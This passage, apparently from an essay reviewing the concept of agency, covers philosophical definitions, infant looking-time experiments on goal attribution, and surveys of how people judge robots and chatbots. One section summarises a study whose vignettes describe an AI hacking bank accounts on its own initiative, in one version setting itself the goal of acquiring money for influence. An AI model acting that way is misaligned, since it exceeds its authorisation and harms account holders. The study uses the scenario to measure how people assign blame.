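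People who start from similar human cases can also disagree about how far to extend the concept. In *I Act Therefore I Live?*, Tomczyk compares a notion of agency based on intention with one based on self-maintenance and argues that only the second can show that groups containing people are autonomous agents. She uses the three conditions of Barandiaran and colleagues, who had set collective agency aside. List and Pettit extend agency to companies on the basis of judgements and plans, which are much closer to intentions than self-maintenance is. They disagree with Tomczyk about whether a group can have such states in its own right.

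The chatbot is a hard case for another reason. Floridi's 2023 article on ChatGPT is titled *AI as Agency Without Intelligence*, but a chatbot without tools does nothing until somebody writes to it, so it is doubtful that it meets the autonomy condition. It can adjust to what a user has already written, but one could say that only the text has changed and not the rule for answering, as with the beads in Menace.

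Figà-Talamanca, in *From AI to Octopi and Back*, argues that an octopus's tentacles also satisfy Floridi and Sanders's conditions for agency. She denies that existing AI systems are agents comparable to organisms. If the tentacles are not agents, the conditions are too broad. Floridi and Sanders could accept tentacles as agents, as they accept matchboxes, but their notion would then be less useful for comparing AI systems with animals.

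### The thermostat

Much of the dispute about thermostats is about what counts as a representation. The computer scientist John McCarthy wrote in 1979 that even thermostats can have beliefs, such as that the room is too hot, too cold or fine. If so, a thermostat meets List and Pettit's conditions, since it also has a temperature setting and acts on both the belief and the setting. In *True Believers*, Dennett imagines improving the device step by step, for example by adding an eye that detects shivering occupants and a way of ordering more fuel. The simple thermostat's states have little to do with heat in particular, because the same switch could control something else, while the improved device's states would fit hardly anything except its own house. Dennett sees no single step at which real representation begins.

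Barandiaran and colleagues also rule out systems that only satisfy norms imposed from outside, as a thermostat does. They allow norms that come from others, as many of people's norms come from parents and teachers, as long as the individual makes the norm its own and is affected in some way by succeeding or failing at it. A bacterium that swims the wrong way may starve, but a thermostat is no worse off if the room freezes.

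But we could build a thermostat whose circuit works only above ten degrees. If the room got colder, the circuit would fail, the heater would stop and neither could restart. The circuit and the warmth would depend on each other, rather like the processes in a cell, and the thermostat would keep itself running by heating the room. It seems to meet the conditions, though few people would think it had become an agent.

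Barandiaran and colleagues could exclude it by further requiring that the regulation come from the system as a whole and not from a part that follows a fixed norm. However, they admit they have not settled what to say about reflexes, which also work independently of the rest of the organism.

### One concept or several

Someone who already thinks of agents as a cluster might sort cases quite differently from any of the four lists. In a thread on the online forum LessWrong, one commenter was asked which of 20 things were agents. The commenter called agents an "empirical cluster" that share properties such as learning and planning to steer toward narrow targets, and saw no natural sharp definition. They counted a nematode worm, an ant swarm, a dog, a human, Amazon, a robot arm, a self-correcting rocket and the language model Claude as agents, but not evolution. They called the thermostat "a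 very weak agent, or not an agent", and said it was sometimes useful to think of the United Kingdom as an agent.

These are one person's answers, given for fun, and they don't show how others would sort the list. It is also unclear what a robot arm has that a thermostat lacks, unless the commenter was thinking of the software that controls the arm.

According to Utrecht University's *Understanding agency, normativity and reasoning*, nobody contests that humans have some capacity for agency, but it is an open question whether animals, plants or machines do. This pattern would arise if "agent" were a cluster concept, because humans have all the relevant features and the disputed cases have only some. It would also arise if "agent" stood for several concepts and humans fell under all of them, since humans have beliefs and desires, learn, sense and act, and keep themselves alive. Agreement about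 humans therefore shows only that "agent" is unlike "bank", whose two main senses have no cases in common.

Hallgren (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance*, suggests that the disagreement arises because different fields use models suited to the predictions they want to make. A slime mould, for example, is a brainless single-celled organism that can find the shortest path through a maze. Hallgren expects a control theorist to see minimal agency in the slime mould's feedback, a cognitive scientist to deny it agency because it has no representation of a goal, and a developmental biologist to see clear goal-directed behaviour. He reconstructs these views from each field's literature, and individual scientists may not hold them.

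The lists seem to describe several concepts rather than one. In a cluster concept, features can make up for one another, so enough planning might compensate for a lack of self-maintenance. Barandiaran and colleagues don't allow this, because they require all three of their conditions. List and Pettit likewise called their 2006 conditions individually necessary. But both groups set out to write definitions, so it is unsurprising that they gave necessary conditions. Barandiaran and colleagues also say that their definition of what they call minimal agency is not meant to fit every legitimate use of the word.

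*Degrees of Agency* treats the lists of conditions as levels, from minimal agency through intentional agency to reasoning agency. But a chess program meets List and Pettit's 2011 middle-level conditions and fails the lowest-level conditions of Barandiaran and colleagues, so meeting the conditions of one level does not guarantee meeting those of a lower one.

A cluster theorist could combine the lists, as Longworth and Scarantino do for art, so that anything that meets at least one of them is an agent. But anything that meets one of the other three lists presumably also meets Russell and Norvig's condition, because it senses its surroundings and acts on them. The combined definition would then cover just what their condition covers, and all agents would have something in common after all. The writers would agree on one necessary condition and disagree about what to add to it. Even this agreement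 may be only verbal, since Barandiaran and colleagues think we can't tell what counts as acting until we know what an agent is.

We could test whether two writers share a concept by asking them to set the word "agent" aside. A biologist could grant that a chess program takes in positions and makes moves, and a programmer could grant that it does nothing to keep itself going. If they then had nothing to argue about, they were using two concepts. If they still disagreed about whether the program was an agent, and each thought the other was mistaken, they probably shared one.

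## Experiments on seeing goals in moving figures

Infants cannot use the word "agent", so psychologists study what infants take to have a goal by showing them hands, boxes and circles that move in different ways and timing how long they look. Adults watch similar films and describe or rate what they see. In both cases researchers can add or remove one feature at a time, which helps to show whether people see goals because of one decisive feature or several weaker ones.

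### How looking times work

In a habituation experiment, an infant watches the same short event repeatedly, and her looks get shorter as she loses interest. Once they have fallen to a set fraction of their original length, often half, the researcher counts her as habituated and shows her two new events. If infants on average look longer at one of these, they must have noticed some difference. Researchers usually infer that the infants did not expect the event they looked at longer.

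Critics reply that infants may look longer at an unexpected event simply because it is visually unusual. In a 2024 article by OneNeuro, a neuroscience initiative at Johns Hopkins University, the psychologist Shari Liu asks whether babies who stare at a ball floating in mid-air are responding to the strange sight or to the breach of physics. Experimenters try to separate the two by making the unexpected event look more like what the infant has already seen than the expected event does. *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour* (Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues, 2024), which Liu co-wrote, pooled 76 studies and found that visual novelty and violated expectations affect looking independently. A single result could therefore reflect either, unless the experiment's design rules one out.

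### Reaching hands

In 1998 Amanda Woodward showed infants of six and nine months a person reaching for one of two toys, such as a bear on the left rather than a ball on the right. Once the infants had habituated, Woodward swapped the toys, and the person reached either to the same place for the ball or to the other place for the bear. *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches* (Woo, 2023) reports that the infants looked longer when the person reached to the same place for the ball. That reach repeated the familiar arm movement, so a new movement cannot explain the longer looks. The infants seem to have remembered which toy the person was after. Nine-month-olds who saw an inanimate object in place of the arm did not react this way.

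Other laboratories have found the same pattern, for example in a study of 88 infants, *6- to 8-month-old infants' understanding of goal-directed actions*. The order of events matters too. According to *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* (2026), Duh and Wang found that 14-month-olds attribute a goal to a person who changes her choice of toy if her first three choices were the same, but not if they were mixed, even when the infants see her choose the toy equally often overall.

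But longer looks don't show exactly which goal the infants saw in the action. Feiman, Carey and Cushman (2015) point out that someone who always takes the bear rather than the ball may want the bear or may be avoiding the ball, and that researchers had usually assumed the first. The same problem arose with Scheffler's cat at the mousehole, whose crouching fitted several goals.

Predicting an action is also harder than noticing afterwards that it was odd. In a 2012 study, 11-month-olds seemed to look ahead to the toy a hand had previously grasped, even when the toy had moved. Ganglmayer, Attig and colleagues (2019), in *Infants' perception of goal-directed actions*, tried to replicate this in several laboratories, with samples of 144 and 104. The infants looked ahead to where the hand had gone before, not to the toy. This counts against the idea that infants of this age use goals to anticipate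 what people will do next, but it doesn't overturn Woodward's result, because she measured looks after the hand had arrived.

### Boxes, rods and the backs of hands

Woodward found that infants treated an arm differently from an object, which suggests that infants might attribute goals to people first and only later to other things. On one version of this view, they understand the actions they can perform themselves. On the rival view, they respond to cues that anything could display, such as moving by itself. *The Relation Between Goal-Predictive Gaze Behavior and Imitation* (2025) describes recent theories as allowing for both routes.

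Luo and Baillargeon (2005), in *Can a Self-Propelled Box Have a Goal?*, tested five-month-olds, the youngest infants then known to attribute goals to people. The infants saw a box, apparently moving by itself, approach and touch one of two objects. They took its movements to be directed at that object, much as Woodward's infants had with the hand. Infants can therefore attribute a goal to something that doesn't have a human shape.

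A human hand isn't always enough for infants to see a goal. In 1999 Woodward found that infants did not attribute a goal to a hand that dropped onto a toy with its back downward. In *The early origins of goal attribution in infancy* (2003), Király, Jovanovic and colleagues repeated the experiment but made the hand push the toy to a new place. Infants now did attribute a goal to the hand, so the unfamiliar action needed a visible effect.

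Infants can also attribute goals to actions that they are too young to perform. Liu, Brooks and Spelke (2019) found that three-month-olds, who cannot yet pick things up, looked longer when a person took a needlessly long route to an object and changed its state by touching it. This preference disappeared when there was a short gap in space and time between the reach and its effect. So the infants seem to have been sensitive to whether the reach caused the effect, as well as to its route.

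Szilvia Biro and Alan Leslie (2007) showed infants a rod that could move by itself, reach an object in varied ways, and have an obvious effect on it. Six-month-olds needed more help from these cues than older infants did to see its movement as directed at a goal. Biro and Leslie proposed that infants start with a few cues and learn which others tend to accompany them, so that they need fewer later. If they are right, the same features have different weights at different ages.

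Earlier work had suggested that infants of about six months attribute goals only to humans and humanlike things. In *Goal attribution to inanimate agents by 6.5-month-old infants*, Gergely Csibra (2008) showed infants a box that slightly varied its approach, always within the range of efficient routes, and they attributed a goal to it. He concluded that variability is the most important behavioural cue. This is close to the plasticity that Braithwaite and Nagel tried to build into a definition. A hidden track could explain why a box always takes the same path, but a box that takes different paths to the same place seems to have that place as its goal.

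### The circle that jumps a barrier

Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues (1995), in *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*, showed 12-month-olds a small circle that jumped over a barrier to reach a large circle. A control group saw the same jump, but with the barrier placed where it blocked nothing. Both groups then saw the small circle, with no barrier present, either jump as before or take a new, straight path. Infants who had seen the circle clear the barrier looked longer at the jump than at the straight path, although they had already watched the jump many times. The control group did not look longer at the jump.

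György Gergely and Csibra explain this by a principle of rational action, which says that an agent reaches its goal by the most efficient means its situation allows. If s is the situation, A(s) the movements possible in it, g the goal and C(a) the cost of a movement a, the principle predicts the movement

$$a^* = \underset{a \in A(s),\; a \text{ reaches } g}{\arg\min}\; C(a)$$

Suppose the straight path takes 10 units of effort and the jump takes 14. While the barrier is in the way, the straight path is not in A(s), so the jump is the movement that reaches the large circle with the least effort. Once the barrier is gone, the straight path takes the least effort and the jump is wasteful. In the control group the jump was wasteful from the start, so those infants had no reason to think the small circle was trying to reach the large one, or to expect it to take a straight path.

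Infants may see a goal in the circle's movement without thinking that the circle wants anything. In *Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (1998), Csibra and Gergely distinguish two answers to why the chicken crossed the road. "To get to the other side" mentions only an outcome, while "It wanted to be on the other side" adds a state of mind. They think infants start with explanations of the first kind and later extend them into the second.

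In 1999, they and three colleagues reported that nine-month-olds reacted as the 12-month-olds had, but six-month-olds did not. The nine- and 12-month-olds reacted this way even when nothing in the film showed that the circle moved under its own power, so they did not need evidence of self-propulsion.

Liu and Spelke (2016) tested the simpler explanation that infants expect things to move in straight lines. Their three experiments with 60 six-month-olds used curved paths and an obstacle that the infants had not seen before. The infants still looked longer at the less efficient movement. They even expected efficiency from figures that had previously moved inefficiently.

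The basic effect also appeared in a control experiment in *Young Children's Understanding of Helping as Increasing Another Agent's Utility* (2025), where twenty-four 12-month-olds looked longer when a figure took an unnecessary detour to an object than when it went straight there. The data were about 324 times as probable if infants look longer at detours than if they do not (the Bayes factor). The same study found no evidence that infants of this age understand helping as making things easier for someone else. A larger project with many laboratories, *Infants' social evaluation of helpers and hinderers* (2025), found no preference for a figure that helped another up a hill. Infants could see the climber's goal and not care who helps, so neither result shows that they fail to see it.

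### A furry object with or without a face

In *Whose gaze will infants follow?*, Johnson, Slaughter and Carey (1998) ran the clearest test of whether features can replace one another. They sat 83 infants aged 12 months opposite either a stranger or a brown, furry, dog-sized object with no recognisable body. The object had eyes, a nose and ears in some conditions but not in others. In some conditions it beeped when the infant made a sound and flashed a light when the infant moved. In the others it beeped and flashed just as often, but regardless of what the infant did.

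After a minute, the person or object turned 45 degrees towards one of two lamps. Johnson and her co-authors counted each infant's looks in the same direction and subtracted the looks in the opposite direction. Chance would produce a score of 0.

| What the infant faced | Infants analysed | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Person who responded | 15 | 1.62 |
| Object with a face that responded | 13 | 1.54 |
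| Object without a face that responded | 20 | 1.35 |
| Object with a face that did not respond | 13 | 1.18 |
| Object without a face that did not respond | 19 | −0.46 |

Infants followed the object if it had a face or responded to them, but not if it had neither feature. The score for an object with neither does not differ reliably from chance. If the effects of the two features were additive, responding would add 1.81 to the score and the face 1.64, so an object with both should score about 2.99. It scored 1.54, no more than expected from either feature alone. However, the statistical evidence that the effects were not additive was marginal, and each condition had at most 20 infants.

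A cluster account would predict much of this. Neither the face nor the responses are necessary, and either is enough when the object also has fur, an asymmetrical shape and the ability to turn by itself. Those three features are not enough together, since the object in the last row had all of them. The face and the responses also pass Longworth and Scarantino's test for belonging on the list. Their effects didn't add together, but this is compatible with a weighted sum, because in Hampton's threshold model a second strong feature makes no difference to something already well past the threshold.

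Adults in an earlier experiment by Johnson watched the same object respond, or fail to respond, to someone else. They described it in mental terms, saying, for example, that it was looking around the room, only in the three conditions in which infants followed it. But Beier and Carey (2013) found that, for both infants and adults, seeing an object respond to someone else suggested a mind only when the exchange looked social. Beier and Carey concluded that people have one mechanism for responses to other people and another for responses to themselves, which would mean that this one cue works in more than one way.

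### Triangles, dots and wolves

Adults see goals even in simple moving shapes. For *A Study of Apparent Behavior*, Heider and Simmel (1944) made a stop-motion film in which two cardboard triangles and a disc move around a rectangle with a door. They used some human terms in their own description of the film because a purely geometrical one would have been too complicated. According to Scientific American's *Animating Anthropomorphism*, only one of the 34 people who wrote down what happened used strictly geometrical terms. Nearly everyone else saw the triangles fight, and most thought the big one got locked in the house. *Attributing Social Meaning to Animated Shapes* found similar descriptions with 32 new films and 66 viewers.

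Because the film combines many cues, it doesn't show which of them matter. Patrice Tremoulet and Jacob Feldman (2000) reduced the display to one dot on a blank background, which moved in a straight line and then changed speed and direction once. The more its speed and direction changed, the more alive people judged the dot to be. When a rectangle replaced the dot, people judged it more alive if it pointed the way it was going.

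*Motion context and animacy* replicated the effect and then removed it by adding a single stationary rectangle. When the dot reached the rectangle just as it changed course, viewers tended to see a bounce. It made no difference whether the dot then moved as Newton's laws predict. So a change of course is enough to make a dot look alive only if nothing else seems to have caused it. Tremoulet and Feldman (2006), in *The influence of spatial context and the role of intentionality*, found that surroundings can also strengthen the impression of life, and that this impression goes together with the impression that the dot has intentions.

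In *The psychophysics of chasing*, Gao, Newman and Scholl (2009) programmed one moving shape, the "wolf", to pursue another, the "sheep", so they could check whether viewers were right about the chase. In one task people had to find the chase among the moving shapes. In another they controlled the sheep and tried to escape. The researchers varied "chasing subtlety", the largest angle by which the wolf could stray from heading straight for the sheep. People picked out a wolf that headed more or less straight for the sheep, but had trouble as the angle increased.

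A wolf that strays can still be pursuing. If its heading is equally likely to be anywhere within an angle θ on either side of the sheep's direction, the average share of its speed that takes it towards the sheep is

$$\frac{1}{2\theta}\int_{-\theta}^{\theta}\cos\varphi\, d\varphi = \frac{\sin\theta}{\theta}$$

with θ in radians. This comes to 95 per cent for 30 degrees, 83 per cent for 60 and 64 per cent for 90. A wolf with a subtlety of 90 degrees therefore still heads for the sheep on average, though few people would notice. Perceived pursuit depends on how direct the movement looks and can miss pursuit that is really there.

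Gao and his co-authors found that it also matters whether the shapes face each other. Kawabe (2025), in *Implied object direction from eye location enhances animacy ratings*, gave shapes eyes to show which way they were facing. People rated them as more animate but were no better at detecting chases. A cue can thus make shapes look more alive without helping people see their goals. There is also some evidence from infants. Wagner and Carey (2005), in *12-Month-Old Infants Represent Probable Endings of Motion Events*, tested groups of 20 and 23 infants and concluded that infants connect a chase between two animated balls with its likely ending.

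### Necessary, sufficient or additive

The table shows what these experiments suggest about each cue. "Sufficient" means sufficient given everything else in the display, since no experiment can present a cue by itself.

| Cue | What people or infants judged | Necessary? | Sufficient? | Additive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human hand | What a reach is for | No, a box will do | Not if it only drops onto a toy | Yes, a visible effect helps |
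| Face | Whether to follow a turn | No | Yes, on a furry object | Not with responses |
| Responding to others | Whether to follow a turn | No | Yes, if the exchange looks social | Not with a face |
| Moving by itself | Whether a box or circle has a goal | No | Enough for the box, not for the furry object | Probably, in young infants |
| Varied routes to one end | Whether a box or rod has a goal | No | Yes, if the routes are efficient | Probably, in young infants |
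| Efficient route | Whether a circle has a goal | Disputed | Yes, from about nine months | Not tested |
| Change of speed or direction | Whether a dot is alive | No | Often, unless it seems to bounce | Yes, bigger changes look more alive |
| Direct pursuit | Whether one shape chases another | Roughly | Usually | Yes, facing the sheep helps |

The rows cannot be combined into one list of features for agency, because following a turn, expecting a straight path and rating a dot as alive may involve different judgements. An infant could follow the furry object's turn because the object seems to see or communicate, without thinking that the object is trying to achieve anything.

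### Many cues or one principle

Gergely and Csibra can explain why several of the cues work. Varied routes show that the outcome stays the same while the path changes, and a visible effect shows which outcome that is. Moving by itself suggests that the figure could have gone elsewhere. On this view the cues are signs of goal-directedness but not part of it, as grey hair is a sign of being a grandmother. The control group in the barrier experiment is good evidence for the view, since the circle made the same jump in both groups and only its relation to the barrier differed. A list that gave separate weights to jumping and to barriers could not explain why the groups responded differently.

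A cluster theorist can, however, add "takes an efficient route given its surroundings" to the list and give it a high weight. The accounts then differ only over cases where efficiency is missing or irrelevant, such as the furry object. It didn't go anywhere, so it had no route that could be efficient, yet infants followed its turns if it had a face. Gergely and Csibra could reply that following a turn has little to do with goals. That is plausible, but then their principle covers only part of what makes something seem like an agent.

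Liu and Spelke's inefficient figures are harder to reconcile with a strict version of the principle. If infants see a goal only where movement is efficient, they should have had no expectations about a figure that had wasted effort, but they expected it to take the path that required less effort. A likely explanation is that cues such as starting to move unaided led them to treat the figure as an agent, and that they then used efficiency to predict what it would do. On this reading, any of several cues can lead infants to see an agent, and the principle works the same way whichever cue is present. This explanation fits the results better than either account alone, though the evidence comes largely from small groups of infants in a few laboratories.

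The two views are also closer than their names suggest. Király and colleagues, including Gergely, describe Gergely and Csibra's theory as a cue-based approach, because infants need cues to tell which actions its principle covers.

Infants may expect an agent to act coherently as well as efficiently. In *Core Intuitions of Psychological Non-Contradiction* (2026), infants saw either actions with contrary goals or a baseline event, and then learned whether one person or two had been there. How long they looked at one person and at two depended on which event they had seen. The researchers take this as a sign that infants assume a single agent acts coherently. The effect was only just statistically significant (p = 0.044). If it holds up, infants expect something like Okasha's unity of purpose.

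### From infants' expectations to adults' concepts

None of the infants could put a concept of agent into words, and a difference of a few seconds in average looking time doesn't show where any one infant would draw the line between agents and other things. It doesn't measure degrees of agency either. An infant who looks for 17 seconds at one event and 10 at another has not judged the first figure to be 1.7 times as much of an agent. Infants who react to a self-propelled box may have no category of agents at all, only expectations about how certain things move. Dogs seem to have such expectations too. Gedai, Miklósi and Abdai (2026) report in *Perception of animacy leads to expectation of goal-directed behaviour in dogs* that dogs expect goal-directed behaviour from something that appears animate.

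Adults can see a goal in a figure without believing that the figure has one. Heider and Simmel's viewers wrote about a bully and a fight, but presumably none of them thought that a cardboard triangle wanted anything. By contrast, people who rate robots and chatbots may believe that the machine has goals. People's existing beliefs also influence what they see. In *Shared and Individual Tuning Curves for Social Perception* (2026), viewers were told that moving dots were children in a park, which the researchers considered a more effective way to make the dots seem alive than adding eyes.

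The experiments are limited as evidence about agency itself, because hardly any of the moving figures had goals. An experimenter turned the furry object with a hidden handle, and somebody drew or programmed the circles and wolves. The results fit Okasha's suggestion that people project goals onto things that have nothing else in common, but they don't show that real agents have nothing else in common. Ducks mistake wooden decoys for ducks, yet real ducks share more than looking alike to other ducks.

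## Surveys of how people judge animals, robots and chatbots

People can see a goal in a moving triangle while knowing that it has none, so researchers have to ask them what they believe about a dog, a robot or a chatbot. In most surveys, researchers ask which mental capacities a thing has, such as planning or feeling pain, and look for patterns in the answers.

### Thirteen characters and two dimensions

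In *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) asked visitors to a website to compare 13 characters: a frog, a family dog, a wild chimpanzee, a seven-week-old fetus, a baby, a five-year-old girl, a woman, a man, a man in a persistent vegetative state, a dead woman, God, a robot called Kismet, and the respondent. For each survey, the respondent chose one of 18 capacities and compared all 78 possible pairs of characters on it, using a five-point scale with "both equally" in the middle and "much more this one" at each end. For planning, the question was which character was more capable of making plans and working toward a goal. In total, 2,040 people completed 2,399 surveys.

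The researchers then ran a factor analysis on the characters' average scores. Factor analysis identifies groups of questions whose answers rise and fall together, and replaces each group with one underlying score, called a factor. A question's loading on a factor is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely its answers follow that score.

Two factors accounted for 97 per cent of the variation. Gray and her co-authors named one Experience, which covered hunger, fear, pain, pleasure, rage, desire, personality, consciousness, pride, embarrassment and joy. They named the other Agency, which covered self-control, morality, memory, recognising emotions, planning, communication and thought. People rated God high on agency and low on experience. Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017), in *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life*, describe the robot as rated very low on experience and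 middling on agency.

Respondents also thought that characters with more agency deserved more punishment for causing a death (a correlation of 0.82, compared with 0.22 for experience). They said it would be more painful to harm characters with more experience (0.85, compared with 0.26 for agency). But the link between agency and punishment is partly a result of how agency was measured, because the agency score includes the capacity to tell right from wrong.

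Gray and colleagues report that experience accounted for 88 per cent of the variation and agency for 8 per cent, which makes agency look like an afterthought. These shares come from before the rotation, a step in which researchers redraw the axes so that each lines up with one group of questions. After it, a factor's share is the sum of its squared loadings λ divided by the number of questions:

$$\text{share} = \frac{1}{18}\sum_{i=1}^{18} \lambda_i^2$$

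With Gray and colleagues' published loadings, this comes to about 48 per cent for each factor. Still, the 88 per cent figure means that a single scale from no mind to an adult human mind captures most of the differences between the characters. The second dimension is needed mainly for exceptions such as God.

The analysis correlates capacities across only 13 characters, several of them very unusual. The expert reviewers of the HRI Scale Database (2025), a catalogue of questionnaires for research on people and robots, note that the method of comparison was nonstandard and that nobody formally validated the individual questions. The description of Kismet may also have affected its score. Gray and colleagues told respondents that Kismet perceives social signals and "delivers his own signals back", which credits the robot with communication, one of the agency capacities being rated.

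### Planning, memory, self-control and morality

The agency factor combines capacities that can occur separately. A chess program plans but has no morals, and a person with severe memory loss may still have self-control. A machine with an excellent memory and no sense of right and wrong could get the same middling agency score as a creature with a little of each capacity, so we can't tell from Kismet's score which kind of thing people took it to be.

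Weisman and colleagues suspected that the survey's design had hidden such differences. Gray's respondents each compared many characters on one capacity, so they never had to consider how the capacities were related. Weisman's team instead asked each person to rate one or two characters on 40 capacities, from 0 ("not at all capable") to 6 ("highly capable"). They ran four studies with about 400 US adults in each. Three used only a beetle and a robot, and the fourth used 21 characters, from a stapler to an adult.

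All four studies produced three factors, named body, heart and mind. Body covered hunger and pain, heart covered pride and guilt, and mind covered seeing and remembering. The table shows where the seven capacities from Gray's agency factor ended up.

| Capacity | Loading on Gray and colleagues' agency factor | Strongest loading in Weisman and colleagues' first study |
|---|---|---|
| Self-control | 0.97 | Heart, 0.57 |
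| Telling right from wrong | 0.93 | Heart, 0.62 |
| Memory | 0.91 | Mind, 0.71 |
| Recognising emotions | 0.83 | Heart, 0.72 |
| Planning, or working toward a goal | 0.82 | Mind, 0.62 |
| Communication | 0.74 | Mind, 0.64 |
| Thought | 0.73 | Heart, 0.55 (body, 0.51) |

Free will and intentions, which Gray's survey did not include, loaded mostly on the body factor (0.71 and 0.54). This may be because people think beetles have both hunger and free will and robots have neither, so the factor partly separates animals from machines. But free will loaded 0.60 on the body factor in the study with 21 things, so the contrast between beetles and robots can't be the whole explanation.

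In *How Many Dimensions of Mind Perception Really Are There?* (Malle 2019), the agency factor also split, but differently. The psychologist Bertram Malle gave 148 students a page of statements about one of 16 things, including a rabbit, a large company and "the most advanced robot in 2050". They rated each statement, such as that the robot can feel joy, from "definitely not true" (0) to "definitely true" (7). He too found three dimensions, which he called Affect, Moral and Mental Regulation, and Reality Interaction. Remembering and communicating grouped with perception. Planning grouped with morality and empathy, whereas for Weisman's respondents working toward a goal grouped with seeing and hearing.

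Malle argues that the two dimensions into which agency split correspond to two more specific meanings of the word. One is regulating one's own conduct, and the other is moving from perceiving and learning to acting. The two dimensions had a correlation of 0.42 when the analysis allowed them to correlate.

The number of dimensions researchers find depends on what they ask. When Weisman and colleagues used Gray's method of comparing characters, they found two dimensions, both with the original 18 capacities (248 people) and with their own 40 (549 people). Malle's last study found three dimensions when 304 people rated what an adult, a toddler or a robot can do, and five when another 159 rated what they would like a robot to be able to do. Weisman and colleagues suggest that people use one framework to tell beings apart and another to think about the parts of a mind.

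These researchers used "agency" as a name for a set of answers that go together. None of them asked whether a frog or a robot was an agent. A loading of 0.91 for memory means that the characters people credited with memory were mostly those they credited with self-control and planning. It doesn't mean that memory counts heavily toward being an agent, as a weight in a prototype would. Two features can occur together in nearly every familiar case, as feathers and beaks do, and still matter very differently to what makes something a bird. The surveys therefore suggest candidate features for a cluster account of "agent", but they don't show how much each one counts.

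### Did the robot want to, or was it calibrating?

Marchesi, Ghiglino and colleagues (2019), in *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?*, tested whether people take Dennett's intentional stance toward robots, explaining what a robot does by its beliefs and desires. They showed 106 Italian speakers 34 short stories, each made of three photographs of a humanoid robot called iCub. Each story came with two sentences, one explaining the robot's behaviour by a mechanical cause, such as calibration or a malfunction, and the other by a mental one, such as curiosity. People moved a slider toward the sentence they found more plausible. Their answers leaned somewhat toward mechanical causes, but a substantial number favoured mental ones.

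Moving the slider toward one explanation moves it away from the other. Dennett considers the two compatible, since someone can know how a chess computer works and still predict its moves by assuming that it wants to win. A score of 50 could mean that a person thinks both explanations are right, thinks neither is, or doesn't know, so it isn't evidence that people think the robot half wants something.

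Describing behaviour without suggesting a mind also proved difficult. Marchesi and colleagues first showed the sentences, without pictures, to 14 people with philosophy degrees, who rated them from 0 (totally mechanistic) to 10 (totally mentalistic). The sentences meant to be mentalistic averaged 8.2, but those meant to be mechanistic averaged 4.3, close to the middle, and the researchers rewrote 15 sentences. They had replaced the robot's name with "Agent A", and the word "agent" may have suggested a mind.

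Some people are much readier than others to explain a robot's behavior by mental states. Spatola, Marchesi and Wykowska (2021) developed a revised test for this reason in *The Intentional Stance Test-2*, and *I Am Looking for Your Mind* distinguishes "mentalistically inclined" from "mechanistically inclined" people. *Social Robots to Test Flexibility of Human Social Cognition* reports that Levin and colleagues gave people scenarios with open endings and found that they ascribed intentions significantly more often to humans than to artificial agents.

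### Chatbots

Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, surveyed 410 US adults about ChatGPT in July and August 2024, when chatbots were much less capable than they are now. Participants rated how far ChatGPT had each of a list of mental capacities, such as planning, by choosing a number between 1 and 100, with higher numbers for more of the capacity. Ten questions were about intelligence, including planning, deciding, memory and reasoning, and another ten were about experience, such as fear, guilt and hope.

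ChatGPT's average rating was 59 for intelligence and 12 for experience. The difference is very large, at 1.94 times the standard deviation of the gap between each person's two scores. So the same machine can score high on one dimension and low on the other, as Kismet did to a lesser degree. But the intelligence questions left out self-control and morality, the capacities most closely tied to Gray's agency factor. If Colombatto and colleagues had included them, ChatGPT might have scored lower on intelligence.

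The two scores also predicted how often participants took advice from the chatbot. Participants judged which of two countries had more people, and could change their answers after seeing advice they believed came from ChatGPT. Those who rated its intelligence higher took its advice more often, while those who credited it with more experience took it slightly less often. This suggests that the ratings reflect real differences in how people treat a chatbot.

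Features of the conversation affect people's answers too. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals*, a 2026 review, reports that people see more consciousness in a chatbot if it expresses doubt about itself, uses an emotional tone or refers to its own past. *AI models as consciousness attributors* (2026) describes a survey in which the same cue made some people more inclined to call a chatbot conscious and others less. A prototype model can allow for this only if a feature's weight is positive for some people and negative for others. An average weight of zero might then mean either that nobody cares about the feature or that people care a lot but disagree.

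Evidence is mixed on whether people more familiar with AI attribute more consciousness to language models. The 2026 review cites a US survey in which they did. But the share of people who gave ChatGPT the lowest possible rating for consciousness was 33 per cent in an earlier survey and 43 per cent in Colombatto and colleagues' survey 13 months later, when chatbots were more familiar. The later survey also included the advice task, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable.

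### An AI that hacks a bank

Holding something responsible for what it did is close to treating it as an agent. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026), people in the UK and the US read about a widely used AI system that hacked hundreds of accounts at a bank. They rated each party's causal role and blame, among other things, from 0 to 100.

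In the second of five studies, Carro and Lagnado gave each of about 160 people one of three versions. With low autonomy, the user told the AI to make money by breaking into the accounts. With medium autonomy, he asked it to "generate money quickly" and it decided to hack the bank. With high autonomy, he only mentioned that he wanted money for a political campaign, and the AI set itself the goal of acquiring money to increase its influence. The table gives the average ratings.

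| Autonomy | AI's causal role | User's causal role | AI's blame | User's blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 62 | 82 | 47 | 87 |
| Medium | 80 | 51 | 74 | 50 |
| High | 78 | 48 | 73 | 49 |

Between low and medium autonomy, the AI's causal role rose by 0.66 standard deviations and the user's fell by 1.19. Between medium and high autonomy, both changed by less than 0.1 standard deviations. This pattern looks more like a threshold than a steady increase. People seem to have cared whether the AI chose its own means, but not whether it also chose its own goal.

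However, three versions are too few to establish the shape of a curve, and the groups of just over 50 people were too small to rule out a modest rise between medium and high autonomy. The user was a criminal in the first version but had done nothing wrong in the other two, so people may have been reacting to his guilt as well as to the AI's independence.

Carro and Lagnado's third study swapped the roles, so that the AI asked for money and the human decided to hack the bank. People gave the human an average blame rating of 94, compared with 74 for the AI that had made the same decision in the earlier study, a difference of 0.94 standard deviations. People therefore don't assign similar responsibility for similar behaviour, and a behavioural definition of agency would miss something that matters to their judgements.

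In the fifth study, Carro and Lagnado described the AI as a language model that planned the steps and a separate tool that carried them out. When the user hadn't asked for a crime, people gave the tool a larger causal role than the model (78 compared with 69, a difference of 0.34 standard deviations). Participants may have applied a general rule that whatever is closest to the harm did most to cause it, so they didn't necessarily judge the tool to be more of an agent.

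### One peak or two

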